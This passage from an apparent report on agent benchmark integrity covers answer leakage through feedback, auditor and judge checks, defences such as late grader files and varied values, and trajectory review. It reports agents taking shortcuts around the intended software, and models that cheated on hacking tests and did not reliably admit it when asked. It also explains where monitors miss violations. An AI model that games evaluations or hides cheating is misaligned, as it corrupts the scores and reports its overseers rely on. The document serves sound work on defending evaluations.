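Feedback can also reveal most of the solution without stating the final answer. Zhou and colleagues measured the effect of such partial information on competition mathematics problems that Gemini 1.5 Flash and Pro had each solved less than 10% of the time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet divided each worked solution into three hints, with instructions not to reveal the final answer. With all three hints, accuracy rose from almost 0% to about 80%.

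The last hint may have left the agent little to do but arithmetic, so other hints might have a smaller effect. Still, the experiment shows that hiding the final number from the agent is not enough. For SkyHigh, "you missed the flight on 5 October" doesn't include the total, but the agent learns from it which record to add.

Zhou and colleagues deliberately gave hints to make a very hard benchmark more informative. Two models scored nearly the same with no hints and with all three, but were easiest to tell apart with one or two. However, hints don't help all models equally. GPT-4o did at least as well as Gemini 1.5 Pro without hints, but with hints it fell more than 30 points behind even Gemini 1.5 Flash. An accidental leak of part of the solution could therefore change the models' ranking as well as raise their scores.

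### Test-time auditing in Gym-Anything

Aggarwal and colleagues use feedback to make agents more persistent. When the agent reports that it has finished, a second model, the auditor, looks through all the screenshots and decides whether the task is complete. If not, it explains what is missing and the agent continues. The auditor doesn't see the agent's reasoning, because the researchers found that seeing it biased the auditor's assessment.

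The judge that produces the final score has the expected values, but the paper's description of the method mentions only the trajectory as the auditor's input. If that is its only input, the auditor can point out that the agent never saved a report, but it could find out that a saved total of 125 should be 135 only by working out the answer from the screenshots.

Auditing raised Gemini 3 Flash's pass rate on the 200 long tasks from 11.5% to 14.0%, with the same limit of 2,000 steps. If the auditor had used the judge's note, part of that gain could have come from leaked information. As described, the auditor did not use the note, so the gain reflects a second look at the work, though a difference of five tasks could also be chance.

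### Correct values reached by the wrong route

Gym-Anything's integrity checklist has three or four items and can set the whole score to zero. The items cover whether the agent used the intended software, worked through the software's interface instead of editing its files, and avoided exploiting anything left in the environment. The prompt tells the judge not to treat an honest failure as cheating.

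Aggarwal and colleagues applied this checklist to about 3,000 runs by Gemini 3 Flash and reviewed the judge's flags by hand. Among runs that scored above 75, 15 of the judge's 21 flags were correct. With so few flags, the true share of correct ones could be anywhere from about 50% to 86%.

In 18 of the 21 flagged runs, the agent had already failed part of the main checklist, so the flag could lower its average score but not its pass rate. The other three runs had perfect scores and all three flags were wrong, so the integrity checklist could have overturned only legitimate passes in this sample. Three runs in 3,000 hardly affect the pass rate, but a developer would be wise to have a person check any flag on a perfect run.

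Nobody counted the violations that the judge missed. The judge receives only every third screenshot from the middle of a run, so it would miss a shortcut visible in only one of those screenshots about two times in three. Results from a different detector give some idea of how many violations it may have missed. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) tested its detector on 53 science runs that people had labelled. The detector caught 29 of the 38 runs in which the agent had copied from a source, and wrongly flagged 2 of the 12 in which the agent had derived the answer. If Gym-Anything's checklist caught the same share of violations, its 15 correct flags would imply a total of about 20.

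Most of the published cases don't involve a leaked answer. In a digital forensics task, the agent followed the investigation correctly but filled its report with a placeholder instead of the file fingerprints on the screen. In another task, the agent was supposed to write an experiment in PsychoPy's editor, but it couldn't operate the editor and wrote a working script in the terminal instead. A third case was partly due to a flaw in the task. The agent was supposed to use the data to find a bot among the participants in a psychology experiment, but the instruction gave the bot's ID, and the agent just excluded that ID.

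The case from Epi Info, a program for epidemiologists, is harder to judge. The agent had to assess a cluster of eight cases of a disease where 3.6 were expected. It opened the right calculator but typed 3.1.16 instead of 3.6, and the program displayed a probability of 0.9999998. The agent's report gave 0.0307893. This is the correct probability of seeing eight or more cases when the average is 3.6:

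P(X ≥ 8) = 1 − Σ e^(−3.6) · 3.6^k / k!, summed over k = 0 to 7

The program never displayed that value, so the agent had most likely calculated it on its own. The judge marked the integrity item as failed, and the run scored zero. Aggarwal and colleagues count this flag as correct.

There is a good argument for the zero. The task required Epi Info's calculator, and knowing a formula is a different skill from operating a program. NIST, the agency that includes CAISI, says that if a model can raise its score by cheating, without improving at the skill being tested, the score is less useful for decisions about real-world adoption. A reader of the report would also assume the figure came from the program, but couldn't reproduce it from what the agent had typed.

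But a zero doesn't distinguish this run from one in which the agent did nothing. The agent opened the right tool and tried to enter the right numbers, and there is no sign that it had seen the expected value. If it had copied 0.9999998 into the report, it would have badly misled the reader by making an unusual cluster look ordinary, but it would probably have kept its points for the earlier steps.

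The run should count as a failure, because the agent never corrected its typing error and re-ran the calculation. Zero seems too harsh for the average score, though. The grader could keep the points for the steps shown in the screenshots, withhold the points for the result, and record the violation separately. Zero fits Scale's financial reports better, because the agent did none of the analysis there.

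### What each defence costs

No single defence covers every route.

| Defence | Main cost | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Add grader files only after the run | The agent can't run the tests while it works | Answers in set-up files, online or in training data |
| Restrict network access | Loss of documentation, software packages and real research | Files in the environment and training data |
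| Vary the values in each run | New data and expected values to generate and check | Any file that contains the new values |
| Recalculate results from the submitted work | A calculation for each task, and more detailed submissions | An agent that copies the underlying work too |
| Withhold values from feedback | Less help for an agent that could correct itself | Repeated guessing, and every other route |

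The easiest of these measures is to add the grader's files late. Harbor, a framework for running agent tests, copies the tests in at runtime, and copies the reference solution only when somebody runs it to check the task. Harbor's *LLM-as-a-Judge* shows how to supply a model judge's access keys only during grading. In Gym-Anything, the judge works from screenshots, so its note doesn't have to enter the environment. The set-up scripts are a greater concern, because they run in the environment and may contain the planted values. Gym-Anything makes shared folders read-only by default, which prevents an agent from changing the files in them but not from reading them. CUA-Gym's information barrier hides the scripts from the check's author but not from the agent under test, so it doesn't address this problem.

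Restricting network access hinders agents more on some tasks than on others. CAISI found that agents mostly used the internet to install software. According to CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*, its coding tests now run fully offline, while its hacking tests allow package installation and access to a list of approved sites. Blocking a search agent's internet access would remove the ability being tested. Sonar Deep Research scored roughly three times as high on Humanity's Last Exam with search as without it.

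For search agents, evaluators have to filter the web instead, and filters are incomplete. Han and colleagues found that people had re-uploaded benchmarks whose owners restrict access. Some had also removed the canary string, a marker developers use to keep test data out of training. Perplexity's date filter relies on information that many pages lack. The researchers recommend using several overlapping filters, searching the logs for exact test questions, and publishing an account of both.

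Varying the values is the best protection against agents remembering the answer or finding it published. For SkyHigh, a set-up script could choose new flight times for each round of testing and calculate the new total. Every agent in the round should get the same times, so that differences in difficulty don't affect the comparison. The script would also have to check that a total that wrongly includes a distractor still falls outside the tolerance. This method works only for planted data, because a script can't change facts about the world, such as the radius of WASP-12b.

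The grader can recalculate a result only if the agent submits enough to recalculate it from. The SkyHigh file contains one number, so the instruction would have to ask for a list of the flights as well. An agent that had read the judge's note could copy the flights too, since the note lists both. With code, the grader can run the agent's program on inputs the agent has never seen. CAISI suggests hidden tests with different values, which would catch a program that just contains the expected outputs.

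Limiting feedback does little harm in a benchmark, where the agent can learn its score after the last attempt. A useful rule is that feedback during a run should mention only unmet requirements that the instruction already states, such as a missing file. Reinforcement learning can't withhold the score, because the model learns from it. Over many attempts at the same task, a model could learn to write 135 without being told why. Varying the values also helps here.

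### Reviewing the trajectories

Evaluators need to check whether these measures worked, and asking the agent isn't a reliable way to do so. CyberScoop reports on tests by the UK's AI Security Institute in which models from OpenAI and Anthropic attempted hacking challenges. All of the models tried to cheat. They did not reliably admit it when asked, and they often didn't mention it in their written reasoning.

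Reviewing each run separately can also miss a pattern, such as the same unexplained answer in dozens of runs. DebugML's *Agentic safety testing* presents Meerkat, which groups similar runs and searches the suspicious groups more closely. Meerkat found widespread cheating by developers on a leading agent benchmark.

Clear rules make the review easier. CAISI had never told agents not to look up Cybench flags online. On another benchmark, it had banned looking up "any additional information", even though it considered downloading the source code reasonable. After CAISI rewrote the rules, its reviewing models raised fewer false alarms.

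Those models also did better when they had the intended solution, because they could then recognise a run that had succeeded by a different route. Likewise, the reviewer of a SkyHigh run could use the two flights in the judge's note to check that the agent had opened both records before it saved 135. CAISI therefore asks benchmark developers to distribute solutions in a machine-readable form. Agents might find these files too, so CAISI suggests sharing them only on request or protecting them from automated collection.
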